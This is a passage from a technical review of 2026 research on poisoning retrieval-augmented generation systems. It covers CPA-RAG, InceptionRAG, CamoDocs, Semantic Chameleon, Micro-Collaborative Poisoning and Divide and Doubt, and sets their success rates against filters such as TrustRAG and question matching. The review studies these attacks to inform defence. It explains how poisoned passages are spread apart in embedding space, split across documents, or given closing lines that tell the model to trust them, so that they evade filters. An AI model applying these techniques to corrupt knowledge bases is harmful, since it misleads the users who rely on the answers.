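| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 488 | 0.23 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 63 | 0.63 |
| CPA-RAG | 43 | 0.33 |

CPA-RAG's passages are about half as repetitive as those of black-box PoisonedRAG and slightly more predictable than natural text, as measured by perplexity. This helps them evade filters that look for garbled or duplicated passages. Li and colleagues tested paraphrasing the question, checking perplexity, detecting duplicates and retrieving more passages, but no defence that groups passages by meaning.

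Chen and colleagues reported that test in September 2026. On HotpotQA, with five passages injected and five retrieved, CPA-RAG succeeded on 89% to 91% of questions without a defence. Against TrustRAG, it succeeded on 5% with Llama, 3% with Qwen and 10% with Mistral. The results against SeCon-RAG, which also uses clustering, were almost the same, at 5%, 3% and 9%.

Even these low success rates may overstate CPA-RAG's effect against TrustRAG. In the same experiment, the 2023 method that optimises passages only for retrieval, and includes no target answer, scored 5%, 4% and 11%. A model that makes an unrelated error will sometimes give the attacker's answer by chance, and CPA-RAG did no better than this baseline. TrustRAG's memory stage is unlikely to explain most of the drop, because many five-passage attacks succeeded against that stage alone in the developers' tests.

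The repetition rates help explain why the variety was not enough. White-box PoisonedRAG has a lower repetition rate than CPA-RAG, yet it succeeded on only 2% or 3% of HotpotQA questions against TrustRAG. Its optimised openings probably vary the wording while the false texts that follow them stay much the same. Using several generators can likewise produce five styles of writing about the same facts. Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness to the selection procedure, which does not require the final set to be diverse, so any diversity is a by-product of sampling.

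CPA-RAG still succeeded on 81% to 96% of questions against RAGDefender, but PoisonedRAG did just as well, at 87% to 96%. When nearly every retrieved passage is poisoned, a filter that keeps some of the poisoned ones will pass false evidence to the model whether or not the wording varies.

### Two documents that must arrive together

An attack that repeats a claim in several passages can still work if the retriever misses some of them. If the retriever finds each passage with probability 0.6, independently of the others, it finds at least one of five passages 99% of the time. If the attack instead needs both passages of a pair, the retriever finds them both only 36% of the time.

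In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) studied a two-document attack meant to produce harmful advice rather than a false answer to a factual question. The "trigger" document contains harmful instructions, such as how to bypass a login system. The "sleeper" document mostly discusses legitimate practice but includes phrases intended to link the two documents in embedding space. The attacker replaces tokens to bring the trigger closer to the target query and the two documents closer to each other, while keeping the sleeper close to harmless queries.

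Thornton counted an attack as a success only if the retriever returned both documents for the target query and the pair was "stealthy", meaning that harmless queries retrieved it less than 30% of the time. This measure does not test whether the documents resemble each other or whether a filter would remove them. The other papers use the word differently. Zhang and colleagues call CorruptRAG stealthy because it adds only one passage, while Chang and colleagues use the term for AuthChain's ability to keep working against InstructRAG and Astute RAG. For Li and colleagues, concealment means fluent text with little repetition.

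A pilot study compared posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security, with general Wikipedia articles from the FEVER benchmark. It ran nine trials per collection, with ten retrieved documents.

| Collection | Both retrieved | Stealthy | Both conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Stack Exchange | 44.4% | 66.7% | 11.1% |
| FEVER | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 11.1% success rate on the security site represents one success in nine trials. Those trials covered only three scenarios, and the outcome depended heavily on the scenario. The retriever returned both data-theft documents in all three trials, but it also returned them too often for harmless queries. The login documents were always stealthy, but the retriever never returned them together.

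A larger test on the same site, with 50 attacks and five retrieved documents, gave a similar result. The system retrieved both documents in 19 attacks, and 31 attacks were stealthy, but only three met both conditions. If the two conditions were unrelated, about 12 would have met both. (Another of Thornton's tables gives 24 stealthy attacks, which would lower the expected number to nine.) Wording that brings two documents close to one security query probably also brings them close to other security queries.

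A simpler explanation for the FEVER result is that a general encyclopedia contains few articles about computer security, so the planted documents were among the best matches for almost any question on the subject. All 25 attacks in a follow-up on a sample of 2,000 articles had the same problem. Stealth in this sense depends on how much legitimate material the collection already has on the topic.

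Thornton recommends combining embedding similarity with BM25, which matches words. In the 50-attack test, this reduced joint retrieval from 38% to zero. When the attacker optimised for both methods at once, the retriever returned both documents every time, and 20% to 44% of attacks also met the stealth condition. Thornton compares this range with the earlier 38%, but that figure measured joint retrieval alone. With embedding similarity alone, 6% of attacks achieved joint retrieval and met the stealth condition. The later test also used only 2,000 documents, compared with nearly 68,000 in the earlier one, so the results do not establish how much the combined retriever helps against an attacker who prepares for it.

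The experiments also do not show whether the attack needs two documents. When Thornton put both the sleeper and the trigger into the context of five language models, between 47% and 93% of attacks produced harmful instructions. The sleeper alone produced none, which is unsurprising because all the harmful text is in the trigger. Thornton did not test the trigger alone, so it may work just as well without the sleeper.

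Staying out of harmless searches can itself be a warning sign. One of the detectors in the study computes, for each document,

$$\frac{f_{\text{sensitive}}}{f_{\text{sensitive}} + f_{\text{harmless}}},$$

where the two terms are how often sensitive and harmless queries retrieve it. A perfectly stealthy document scores 1. This was the best of the four detectors tested, with an F1 score of 0.63 on FEVER and 0.17 on the security site. A detector that looked for documents repeatedly retrieved together managed only 0.18 and 0.003.

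### A false answer that neither passage states

InceptionRAG does split the claim itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InceptionRAG*, a different team from the one behind CorruptRAG, illustrate it with a question about which country won the 2018 football World Cup. The target answer is Argentina. One passage states that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic tournament, and the other that the same team won both competitions. The model has to combine them to reach the false answer. For a poisoned pair $\Gamma$ and a question $q$ with target answer $R$, the attack tries to maximise

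$$\Pr\big(\Gamma \subseteq \mathcal{E}(q)\big) \times \Pr\big(y = R \mid q,\, \Phi(\mathcal{C} \cup \Gamma)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{E}(q)$ is the set of retrieved passages, $\mathcal{C}$ is the honest ones among them, $\Phi$ is the filter and $y$ is the system's answer.

Zhang and colleagues' description of the passages as harmless in isolation and apparently unrelated to the question is only partly true of the finished attack. To ensure retrieval, they put the question at the start of both passages and its keywords at the end. With Contriever, both passages were retrieved for every question from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and for 95% from MS MARCO. This is far more reliable than the joint retrieval in *Semantic Chameleon*, but the added text makes the passages easier to connect with the question and with each other. In the World Cup example, both statements are also false, so checking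 either one could expose the attack.

Each passage also ends with a short line that tells the model to trust the statement or make the connection. The next table gives success rates with Gemini 2.0 Flash, ten retrieved passages and no defence.

| Version | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No closing lines | 42% | 66% | 40% |
| Randomly chosen lines | 50% | 73% | 41% |
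| Optimised lines, same for every question | 50% | 65% | 22% |
| Lines adapted to each question | 88% | 90% | 83% |

The optimised lines were no better than random ones until the attacker adapted them to each question. The attacker does this by submitting the question and the two passages to the target system and trying other lines if the answer is not the intended one, for up to 25 queries. The main results therefore depend on access that PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG do not assume. The attack without closing lines is a better measure of the split claim's effect alone. Its 42% success rate on Natural Questions is not far above the 32% that Zhang and colleagues report for two PoisonedRAG passages.

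Zhang and colleagues measure stealth by whether an attack survives a filter, mainly AVFilter, which examines how much attention the model gives each passage. With this filter in place, InceptionRAG succeeded on 72.3% of Natural Questions, compared with 16.7% for PoisonedRAG. When the filter blocks an attempt, the attacker can use the filter's response to search for other closing lines, so the result partly tests an adaptive attack. Zhang and colleagues also report that 90.4% of successful attacks survived the filter, but InceptionRAG's success rate fell from 88.0% without the filter to 72.3% with it, which implies at most 82%.

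Other filters did much better. RAGDefender, the clustering filter from 2025, reduced attack success to 29% on Natural Questions, 24% on HotpotQA and 42% on MS MARCO. Two passages make a small group, but the copied question and keywords probably make them look alike. The filter's task is also easier than usual, because it only has to remove one of the two passages to break the argument.

InceptionRAG's success against ReliabilityRAG, on 57% to 79% of questions, is harder to explain. ReliabilityRAG discards any passage that is not enough on its own for the model to answer the question, so it should remove two passages that make sense only together. The model may often have guessed the target answer from the passage that names it, because that passage also contains the question.

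Zhang and colleagues propose a defence that has the model answer from each passage separately, then takes the majority answer. This reduced attack success on all the benchmarks because the model never processes the two halves of the attack together. It also markedly reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, as one would expect, because that benchmark's questions require combining information from several passages.

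## Spreading poisoned passages apart in embedding space (August 2026)

CPA-RAG varied the wording of its passages without checking how similar the final five were. In CamoDocs, which Jung and colleagues published in August 2026, the attacker measures how widely the passages for one question are spread in embedding space and changes words to spread them further. The attacker also leaves the question out of the passages, since copying it pulls them closer together and gives a filter an obvious string to match.

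### Harmless text with altered words

Each CamoDocs passage has a harmless half and a false half:

1. A language model writes several harmless drafts on the question's subject and several false drafts that support the target answer.
2. The attacker cuts all the drafts into pieces and pairs each harmless piece with a false one.
3. The attacker replaces words in the harmless pieces to move their embeddings apart.
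4. The attacker joins each altered piece to its false partner to make a passage.

The false pieces stay as they are, because they have to make the answering model give the false answer. Cutting up each draft spreads its content over several passages, which should make the passages a little less alike.

For B harmless pieces with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_B$, the attacker tries to increase

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} \lVert e_j - c \rVert, \qquad c = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} e_j.$$

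The point $c$ is the centre of the group, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the average distance from it. If all the pieces had the same embedding, $\mathcal{L}$ would be zero.

Jung and colleagues find useful replacements with a version of HotFlip, the method Zhong and colleagues used to pull passages towards questions. Here it pushes pieces away from their common centre. On its own, HotFlip tends to select rare words that make no sense in context. The attacker therefore uses GPT-2, a small language model, to measure the perplexity of the text with each promising replacement, then keeps the most fluent options and picks the one that raises $\mathcal{L}$ most.

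The resulting text still reads oddly. The readability filter lowered average perplexity from 739 to 401, but in one printed example about a rock compilation album, the altered half still mentions Skype, Snapchat and PowerShell. Perplexities from different set-ups are not strictly comparable, but CamoDocs appears much closer to the 488 that CPA-RAG reports for the garbled text of white-box PoisonedRAG than to natural text.

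Jung and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, and CamoDocs still succeeded on 76% of HotpotQA questions. But they set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any honest passage retrieved, which works out at about 20,500, about fifty times the average for CamoDocs passages. A filter that lenient can catch hardly anything, so the test is weak evidence about whether perplexity would expose the attack.

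The objective also measures only the harmless halves, not the finished passages, and has no term for retrieval, although both omissions matter to the attacker. CamoDocs relies on the passages' subject matter to get them retrieved.

### What the altered words added

Jung and colleagues added the attack's components one at a time and tested each version against TrustRAG on HotpotQA, with Llama 3.1 8B as the language model.

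| Version | Attack success |
|---|---|
| False drafts alone | 8.7% |
| Harmless drafts added | 10.4% |
| Drafts cut into pieces before mixing | 11.5% |
| Words replaced to increase dispersion | 28.7% |
| Readability filter added (full attack) | 29.1% |

Each rate has a standard error of about 1 to 1.5 points, so the first three versions are hard to tell apart. Their rates may also be close to what they would be with no attack, because the model probably gives the target answer to several percent of these questions by mistake, especially since some have only two possible answers. For comparison, PoisonedRAG scored 8.2% against TrustRAG and 7.6% against a filter that removes passages containing the question. Mixing in harmless text therefore did very little until the attacker altered the words.

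Some of the gain comes from damaging the text, even at random. When Jung and colleagues replaced the same number of words at random, the attack succeeded on 16.3% of questions. Random damage accounts for about 5 of the 18 percentage points between the third version and the full attack, and the choice of words accounts for about 13.

A small difference in similarity lies behind these rates. Measured with the embedding model that TrustRAG uses for clustering, the average cosine similarity between poisoned passages was 0.90 after random replacement and 0.84 after chosen replacement. TrustRAG's similarity threshold was 0.88, so the attack only had to move the passages from just above the threshold to just below it, and they remained very similar. An operator could lower the threshold in response, but would then lose more honest passages too.

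Poisoned passages filled 94% of the five retrieved places before TrustRAG's filter acted and about 70% afterwards. CamoDocs succeeded 29% of the time against TrustRAG, compared with about 75% against defences that had no effect on it. Because so many poisoned passages remained after filtering, the difference must come largely from TrustRAG's second stage, in which the model compares the passages with what it learned in training.

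Jung and colleagues also replaced TrustRAG's K-means with DBSCAN, which allows an estimate of each stage's contribution. At the smallest neighbourhood radius, DBSCAN labelled every passage as noise, so the filter removed nothing and only the second stage was working. Attack success was 37% in that setting and 29% with K-means, so K-means clustering lowered it by about eight points.

Success stayed between 37% and 39% at every radius they tried, from 0.5 to 1.0, and they conclude that dispersion makes density-based detection much harder. But the radii may have been too small. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.84 are about 0.56 apart, so a radius of 0.6 should have grouped many of the passages together, yet DBSCAN labelled 99.9% of them as noise. One explanation is that the embeddings were not scaled to length 1, which would make all the distances larger.

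Adding more poisoned passages weakened the attack. As the number per question rose from 10 to 25, success against TrustRAG fell from 29% to 19%, and the share of places that poisoned passages held after filtering fell from 70% to 48%. Jung and colleagues suggest that a larger set forms a denser cluster. But the retriever still returned only five passages. With 25 to choose from, those five could be closer to the question, and would then tend to be closer to one another. The attack may also have weakened because the extra passages came from cutting the drafts into smaller pieces, which left less harmless text to alter in each.

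### Why a substitute embedding model works

CamoDocs takes its gradients from ANCE, a public retriever that stands in for the operator's models. In the main tests, the attacked system used Contriever for retrieval, and TrustRAG used its own embedding model for clustering. The spread carried over to TrustRAG's embedding space, as shown by the fall there from 0.90 to 0.84.

This is surprising, because the passages that Zhong and colleagues built for one retriever almost never worked on another. The difference is probably that Zhong and colleagues had to bring a meaningless string close to particular questions, which meant exploiting peculiarities of a single model, whereas a CamoDocs attacker only has to push texts apart, in any direction. Swapping an ordinary word for an unrelated product name changes what a text is about, so any competent embedding model should place it elsewhere.

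Different models also seem to group ordinary text in similar ways. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) describe a defence that clusters the retrieved passages and keeps the largest group. They clustered with a model unrelated to the retriever, reasoning that an attacker optimises passages only for the retriever's space. They then repeated the test with the retriever's own model. Attacks that began with a paraphrase of the question succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions with the unrelated model and 33% with the retriever's. On HotpotQA the rates were 44% and 53%, a difference that was not statistically significant with 100 questions. These attacks did not use gradients to spread the passages, so the experiment doesn't test CamoDocs directly, but it suggests that an operator gains little just by clustering with a model other than the retriever's.

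Jung and colleagues also tested the attack with different retrievers. On HotpotQA with Llama, its average success rate across seven defences was 61% with Contriever, 51% with Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and 41% with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. By contrast, *Confundo* (2026), which presents another attack built with substitute retrievers and language models, reports no noticeable loss of success against systems whose components are unknown to the attacker.

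CamoDocs probably became less successful with OpenAI's model more because its passages were retrieved less often than because they were less spread out. The filter that looks for a copied question hardly affects CamoDocs, yet success against it fell from 75% with Contriever to 48% with OpenAI's model. Success against TrustRAG fell in roughly the same proportion, from 29% to 21%. If the passages had not stayed spread out with OpenAI's model, success against TrustRAG should have fallen proportionally more than success against the other defences.

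### Results against seven defences

The main experiment used 1,000 questions per benchmark. For each question, it injected ten poisoned passages and the system retrieved five passages, so all five could be poisoned.

Two of the seven defences were TrustRAG and RobustRAG. The others were:

- question matching, which removes passages containing a near-copy of the question
- a plain majority vote among answers drawn from each passage separately
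- an isolation forest, a method for finding outliers, which here discards the two least typical of the five passages
- a safety-trained language model that judges each passage
- reranking, in which a second model picks the best five of 100 candidates

The table gives success rates on HotpotQA for black-box PoisonedRAG, then CamoDocs.

| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
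| Question matching | 8%, 75% | 9%, 76% | 2%, 72% |
| Plain vote | 55%, 59% | 60%, 69% | 57%, 64% |
| RobustRAG | 53%, 53% | 52%, 61% | 47%, 56% |
| Isolation forest | 62%, 76% | 62%, 76% | 61%, 72% |
| Language model as judge | 60%, 71% | 63%, 70% | 65%, 68% |
| Reranking | 62%, 62% | 61%, 57% | 63%, 45% |
| TrustRAG | 8%, 29% | 6%, 24% | 4%, 8% |
| Average | 43.9%, 60.8% | 44.8%, 61.8% | 42.6%, 55.1% |

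Human annotators checked GPT-4.1 mini's judgements of attack success on 100 questions under each defence and agreed with 93% of them. The average success rates from the human and model judgements were within one percentage point of each other.

CamoDocs has a higher average than PoisonedRAG on all three models, but much of its lead comes from question matching, a defence that almost always stops PoisonedRAG. Without question matching, the lead falls from 17 points to 9 on GPT-5.4-mini and from 12.5 to 3 on Claude Haiku 4.5. A real system would run one defence or a chosen combination, so the average across all seven defences doesn't describe any one operator's risk.

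Dispersion also doesn't account for all of the remaining lead. With Llama and the very lenient perplexity filter, which must have removed almost nothing, CamoDocs succeeded on 76% of questions and PoisonedRAG on 65%. The false drafts in CamoDocs may have been more convincing, or the harmless text around them may have helped.

Several of the defences also had little chance of working. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up violates RobustRAG's assumption that most passages are clean, and the plain vote relies on the same assumption. The isolation forest could do harm, because the least typical of the five passages may well be the clean one.

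TrustRAG was the strongest defence against CamoDocs on every model. With TrustRAG, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the target answer only 8% of the time, possibly because that model relied more on its own knowledge. HotpotQA is an old benchmark, and its facts may well have been in the model's training data. On NeoQA, a benchmark of invented news events, CamoDocs succeeded against TrustRAG with Llama on 23% of questions, although TrustRAG also discarded most of the unpoisoned evidence there.

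The older CorruptRAG attack did as well against TrustRAG with much less effort. With Llama, one CorruptRAG passage succeeded on 30% of HotpotQA questions, and ten CamoDocs passages succeeded on 29%. The CamoDocs passages took about 32 minutes to compute on a single graphics card. When Jung and colleagues injected ten CorruptRAG passages instead of one, the filter had a group to detect, and TrustRAG cut the success rate to 8%.

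CamoDocs's advantage over CorruptRAG is in question matching, where the rates were 75% and 6% respectively. AuthChain, which leaves the question out, might pass both filters, but Jung and colleagues did not test it.

### The conflict between retrieval and dispersion

A retriever selects passages for being close to the question, and passages close to the same point cannot be very far from one another. Jung and colleagues state this as a theorem. For passage embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_B$ with centre $c$ and a question embedding $q$,

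$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j}\lVert x_j - q\rVert^2}_{\text{distance from the question}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j}\lVert x_j - c\rVert^2}_{\text{dispersion}} + \lVert c - q\rVert^2.$$

This follows from writing each $x_j - q$ as $(x_j - c) + (c - q)$ and expanding the square. The cross-term disappears because the deviations from the centre sum to zero.

The last term cannot be negative, so dispersion is never greater than the average squared distance from the question. The two are equal only if the centre of the group coincides with the question, which happens when the passages surround it evenly. Copying the question into every passage reduces the left-hand side and so lowers the ceiling on dispersion. (The theorem uses squared distances and whole passages, whereas $\mathcal{L}$ uses plain distances and the harmless halves, but the same tension applies.)

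Clustering filters usually work with cosine similarity, so a version in those terms is more useful. The following derivation is original and does not come from Jung and colleagues' paper. Suppose all the vectors have length 1. Let $s$ be the passages' average cosine with the question, with $s$ positive, and let $m$ be the average cosine between two different passages. Since $c$ is the average of the passages, $c \cdot q = s$. A vector is at least as long as its component in any direction, so $\lVert c \rVert \ge s$. Multiplying out the average gives

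$$\lVert c \rVert^2 = \frac{1 + (B-1)\,m}{B},$$

and therefore

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{B s^2 - 1}{B - 1}.$$

With two passages this becomes $2s^2 - 1$, the bound for a single pair. With five, the average similarity between passages is at least 0.55 when $s$ is 0.8, and at least 0.76 when $s$ is 0.9.

Clean passages are subject to the same bound, so closeness alone doesn't show that passages are poisoned. Jiao and colleagues retrieved the top ten clean passages for 300 questions across the three benchmarks and found an average distance of 0.877 between them. That corresponds to a cosine of about 0.62, even though no one had coordinated the passages. Five poisoned passages this spread out could have an average cosine with the question of at most 0.83. An attacker therefore cannot make passages that match the question almost perfectly and are also as varied as typical clean ones.

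But evading a filter may require much less variety than that. With five passages, the bound forces the average similarity between them above TrustRAG's threshold of 0.88 only when their average cosine with the question exceeds about 0.95. At an average cosine of 0.9, the average similarity can be as low as 0.76. The bound therefore excludes only extreme combinations of relevance and variety, and a set of passages can still be relevant enough to be retrieved and varied enough to pass the filter.

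The bound has two further limits for a defender. It applies within one embedding space, so if the filter and the retriever use different models, closeness in one space does not strictly guarantee closeness in the other. Also, a poisoned passage only has to outrank the clean passages competing for the same K places, not reach a fixed similarity to the question, so the attacker has more freedom on questions where those clean passages rank weakly.

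### Adding the question back

Jung and colleagues tested the conflict by putting the question at the start of every CamoDocs passage. The table gives success rates with Llama 3.1 8B, first without the question and then with it.

| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question matching | 75% → 8% | 40% → 7% | 28% → 12% |
| Plain vote | 59% → 60% | 22% → 49% | 20% → 56% |
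| RobustRAG | 53% → 58% | 25% → 41% | 20% → 48% |
| Isolation forest | 76% → 76% | 42% → 71% | 25% → 70% |
| Language model as judge | 71% → 73% | 36% → 62% | 29% → 68% |
| Reranking | 62% → 71% | 47% → 64% | 35% → 56% |
| TrustRAG | 29% → 10% | 9% → 9% | 16% → 18% |

On HotpotQA, including the question in the poisoned passages helped little, because 94% of the retrieved passages were poisoned even without it. Including it removed most of the attack's success against TrustRAG, as the theorem would suggest, and nearly all of its success against question matching.

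On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, including the question in the poisoned passages roughly doubled or tripled attack success against several defences. The most likely reason for the low rates without the question is that the retriever returned too few poisoned passages, but Jung and colleagues do not report how many it returned on these benchmarks. PoisonedRAG's false texts were also retrieved too rarely on both benchmarks when injected without the question. The reranking results support the same explanation. Reranking raised the success of ordinary CamoDocs passages above the rate in the question-matching row on both benchmarks, probably by promoting poisoned passages that the first retriever had ranked below fifth.

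CamoDocs therefore has strong averages only on HotpotQA. Across the three open models, it averaged 32% to 35% on Natural Questions, compared with 42% to 46% for PoisonedRAG, and 25% to 26% on MS MARCO, compared with 43% to 45%. Even against TrustRAG, the defence that dispersion is meant to defeat, CamoDocs led PoisonedRAG by only 3 to 7 points on these two benchmarks, compared with 16 to 21 points on HotpotQA.

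### How well question matching works

*RefineRAG* (2026), a paper on another poisoning attack, argues that black-box PoisonedRAG's passages are easier to detect because they repeat the question. The question-matching filter in Jung and colleagues' tests compares the question with every stretch of text of the same length in a passage, and removes the passage if the best match is above 80%. The earlier attacks they tested (PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and a prompt injection) all include the question, and each succeeded on less than 12% of questions against this filter, on every benchmark and open model.

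The filter has little effect on accuracy when there is no attack, because unpoisoned passages rarely repeat a question word for word. Accuracy changed by less than a point on HotpotQA and Natural Questions. It fell by about three points on MS MARCO, perhaps because some web pages use common questions as headings.

Paraphrasing the question defeats a filter that compares wording. Bin Munir and colleagues used a similar check on the opening words of each passage. Against attacks that copied the question, adding this check to their clustering stage cut the attack success rate from 33% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 44% to 8% on HotpotQA. When the attacker paraphrased the question, the retriever ranked the passages almost as highly, and the check caught practically none of them.

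A language model can recognise the paraphrase. When Jung and colleagues used Qwen3-4B to do this, the paraphrased versions of the three earlier attacks succeeded on only 6% to 8% of HotpotQA questions. CamoDocs, which contains neither the question nor a paraphrase, still succeeded on 73%. The accuracy test without an attack covered only the version of the defence that compares wording, so it is unknown how many honest passages the language-model version removes. It could remove more than the wording version, since an honest page may well restate the question it answers.

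Question matching can still help against an attacker who expects it. On Natural Questions, CamoDocs passages that included the question succeeded 71% of the time against the isolation forest, which does not check for copied questions. Leaving the question out to evade matching reduced the attacker's success to 40%, because the passages were less likely to reach the model.

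## Giving each poisoned passage a different role (September 2026)

CamoDocs made its passages less similar by changing words in their harmless halves, but the false halves still supported the target answer in much the same way. An attacker can also vary the argument, so that one passage mentions the false answer as background and another presents it as the result of a later check. Two attacks from 2026 assign each passage such a role before a model writes it. The first, Micro-Collaborative Poisoning, keeps most of each passage harmless. The second, Divide and Doubt, also limits how much wording the passages share, and its developers tested it against eight defences.

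### Five mostly harmless passages

Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, divide the support for a false claim among five short passages. About four-fifths of each passage is harmless text on the question's subject. The rest supports the target answer in one of five ways:

- selecting details that make it seem more plausible
- connecting the question to ideas associated with it
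- blurring the difference between it and the correct answer
- treating it as something already known
- stating it briefly and neutrally

Every passage must contain the question's main terms, which helps the retriever find it, and none may mention the correct answer. Unlike InceptionRAG's two halves, these passages all point to the same answer, so the attack should weaken but not fail completely if the retriever misses one.

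Pereira and colleagues wanted to know which features of a RAG system help or hinder such an attack. They took 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO and varied five things:

- the benchmark
- the retriever, which was BM25, an embedding model called BGE, or a graph-based method that follows links between related documents
- the retrieval depth, K, which was 2, 3 or 5
- the database, which was one poisoned collection, two copies of a collection with one poisoned, or two copies with both poisoned
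- the language model, which was Llama 4 Scout or gpt-oss-120b

Every combination of these gives 108 configurations. Pereira and colleagues then fitted a linear regression, in which each coefficient estimates the average effect of one choice while the others stay the same. These are the five largest effects on the attack success rate:

| Change to the system | Change in attack success |
|---|---|
| Poisoning the second copy of the collection as well as the first | +11.0 points |
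| Using gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +8.8 |
| Adding a second, clean copy of the collection | −8.4 |
| Retrieving five passages instead of two | +7.6 |
| Using graph-based retrieval instead of BM25 | −6.4 |

The table only partly supports Pereira and colleagues' claim that poisoning across several databases is the central driver of the attack. Going from one poisoned collection to two poisoned copies raises attack success by only 2.6 points, the net of the first and third rows. Most of the 11 points therefore comes from losing the protection of a clean copy. The share of correct answers follows the same pattern, rising by 12.4 points with a clean second copy and falling by 11.6 when the attacker poisons that copy too.

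The clean copy also contained no new information. It probably helped because duplicate honest passages took some of the K places. A second source with different documents might help more or less than the copy did.

Attack success differed widely between some configurations. BGE generally made the system more robust than BM25 did, but in a regression that included interactions between factors, attack success for BGE on MS MARCO with five retrieved passages was 14.2 points higher than the separate effects would predict.

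### Does the effect come from several passages together?

Pereira and colleagues argue that the attack works because several weak signals together shift the model towards the false answer. They compare it with a direct attack, which opens its passage with a sentence containing both the question and the false claim. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) had tested the direct attack in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, using 432 configurations: the same 108 combinations, repeated with four ways of cutting documents into passages.

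The next table shows how each choice changed the share of questions for which the retriever returned at least one poisoned passage.

| Change to the system | Direct attack | Micro-Collaborative Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| K = 3 instead of 2 | +4.2 points | +8.2 points |
| K = 5 instead of 2 | +9.2 | +14.1 |
| Graph-based retrieval instead of BM25 | −17.0 | −6.8 |
| MS MARCO instead of HotpotQA | −10.3 | −9.0 |

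Retrieval depth mattered more for the distributed attack than for the direct one, and the choice of retriever mattered less. Accumulation would produce both results, but there are simpler explanations. A passage that opens with the question should rank near the top, while a mostly harmless passage that contains only the question's main terms may rank third or fourth and be retrieved only at greater depth. The direct attack also appears to add one passage per question to each poisoned database, compared with five for the distributed attack. With five passages, a retriever can reject most of them and still return one, which would make graph-based retrieval look less protective.

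The measure does not distinguish one retrieved passage from five. To show accumulation, an experiment would have to count how many roles reached the model together and test each role alone. The passage that states the false answer could account for most of the attack's success, as the trigger document might have in *Semantic Chameleon*. With K at 2, the model receives at most two of the five passages, and raising K to 5 added less than eight points to the attack's success.

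Pereira and colleagues did not test the attack against a clustering filter or measure the distances between its passages. One model writes all five passages in the same neutral style and with the same key terms, so they may still cluster together.

### A score for visible poison

Pereira and colleagues did measure how visible the poison is within a single document, using what they call the Document Poisoning Alignment Rate. The score starts by giving each sentence points for signs of poisoning:

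| Sign | Points |
|---|---|
| Contains the target answer | 45 |
| Also contains key terms from the question | up to 35 more |
| Contains both the target answer and the correct one | 10 |
| Reads like an instruction to the model | up to 20 |
| Claims to be official or definitive without support | up to 10 |
| Repeats the question's terms unnaturally often | up to 10 |
| Follows a suspicious sentence or one with the target answer, without naming that answer itself | 20 |

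The total for a sentence cannot exceed 100, and a sentence with at least 70 points counts as poisoned. If $\pi$ is the share of poisoned sentences, $\bar{P}$ the average sentence score and $P_{\max}$ the highest, the document's score is

$$\Delta = 45\,\pi + 0.35\,\bar{P} + 0.20\,P_{\max}.$$

A document that scores below 30 is "normal", one from 30 up to 50 is "suspicious", and one at 50 or above counts as poisoning. Most of the text in the distributed attack scored as normal, while the direct attack had far less normal text and much more that counted as poisoning.

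Pereira and colleagues set the points by judging how openly each sign reveals the attack. Small changes to the points or to the passage's length can change the result, even when the false statement is equally plain. Suppose a passage about Macungie has six sentences, one of which places the borough in Montgomery County, and shows no other signs. That sentence could score 80, and the one after it would get 20 for following it. The document's score is then about 29.3, which counts as normal. With one fewer harmless sentence, the score is 32, which counts as suspicious. Awarding 50 points instead of 45 for the target answer would also make the six-sentence version suspicious, at 30.6.

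Because the formula averages over sentences, text that is four-fifths harmless will tend to score low even if a person or a model would notice the false part. An operator could not use the score to detect poisoning, because computing it requires the correct answer and the attacker's target. It also covers only one document at a time, so a filter that compares the five passages might still catch them even if each one scores low.

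### Planning the passages as a set

Divide and Doubt is aimed at filters that compare passages. Chen and colleagues observe that paraphrasing changes the wording of a passage but often leaves its reasons for the answer unchanged. Unlike CPA-RAG, which left variety to chance, Divide and Doubt makes it a condition that the whole set has to meet:

1. A language model plans the supporting passages one after another. For each, it chooses a document style and a line of support that no earlier passage for that question has used.
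2. A second model checks that the passage follows its plan and that someone reading it alone could recover the target answer.
3. A program measures the shared wording of every pair with ROUGE-L. It limits both the highest score and the average.
4. The first model writes one further passage that questions the evidence for the correct answer, then describes a later or independent check that favours the target answer.
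5. The attacker revises any passage that fails a check, and tests the whole set again.

The attacker then adapts the passages for retrieval. PoisonedRAG's black-box attack copies the same question into every passage, but here each passage gets its own version of the question. With white-box access, the attacker uses the retriever's gradients to optimise a separate opening for each passage.

The second step matters because an instruction to be different can easily produce a passage that no longer supports the answer.

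The passage in step 4 resembles CorruptRAG's, which calls the true answer outdated, but the step 4 passage never names the correct answer. This suits Chen and colleagues' stricter counting rule. The attacker still has to know the correct answer to write the passage. The attacker writes without using the real system's responses or any filter's decisions.

### Success against the clustering filters

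Chen and colleagues tested nine systems, one undefended and eight defended, with three open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral) on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The poison budget and the retrieval depth were both five passages. For a fair comparison, they used the same model to write the passages for PoisonedRAG and Divide and Doubt, with the same questions and target answers.

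The table gives success rates against the two defences that use clustering, averaged over the three models.

| Benchmark and access | TrustRAG: PoisonedRAG | TrustRAG: Divide and Doubt | SeCon-RAG: PoisonedRAG | SeCon-RAG: Divide and Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, black-box | 2.3% | 29.0% | 2.3% | 26.3% |
| HotpotQA, white-box | 2.3% | 36.3% | 2.7% | 38.0% |
| Natural Questions, black-box | 4.0% | 18.3% | 3.7% | 18.7% |
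| Natural Questions, white-box | 3.3% | 26.7% | 6.0% | 27.3% |

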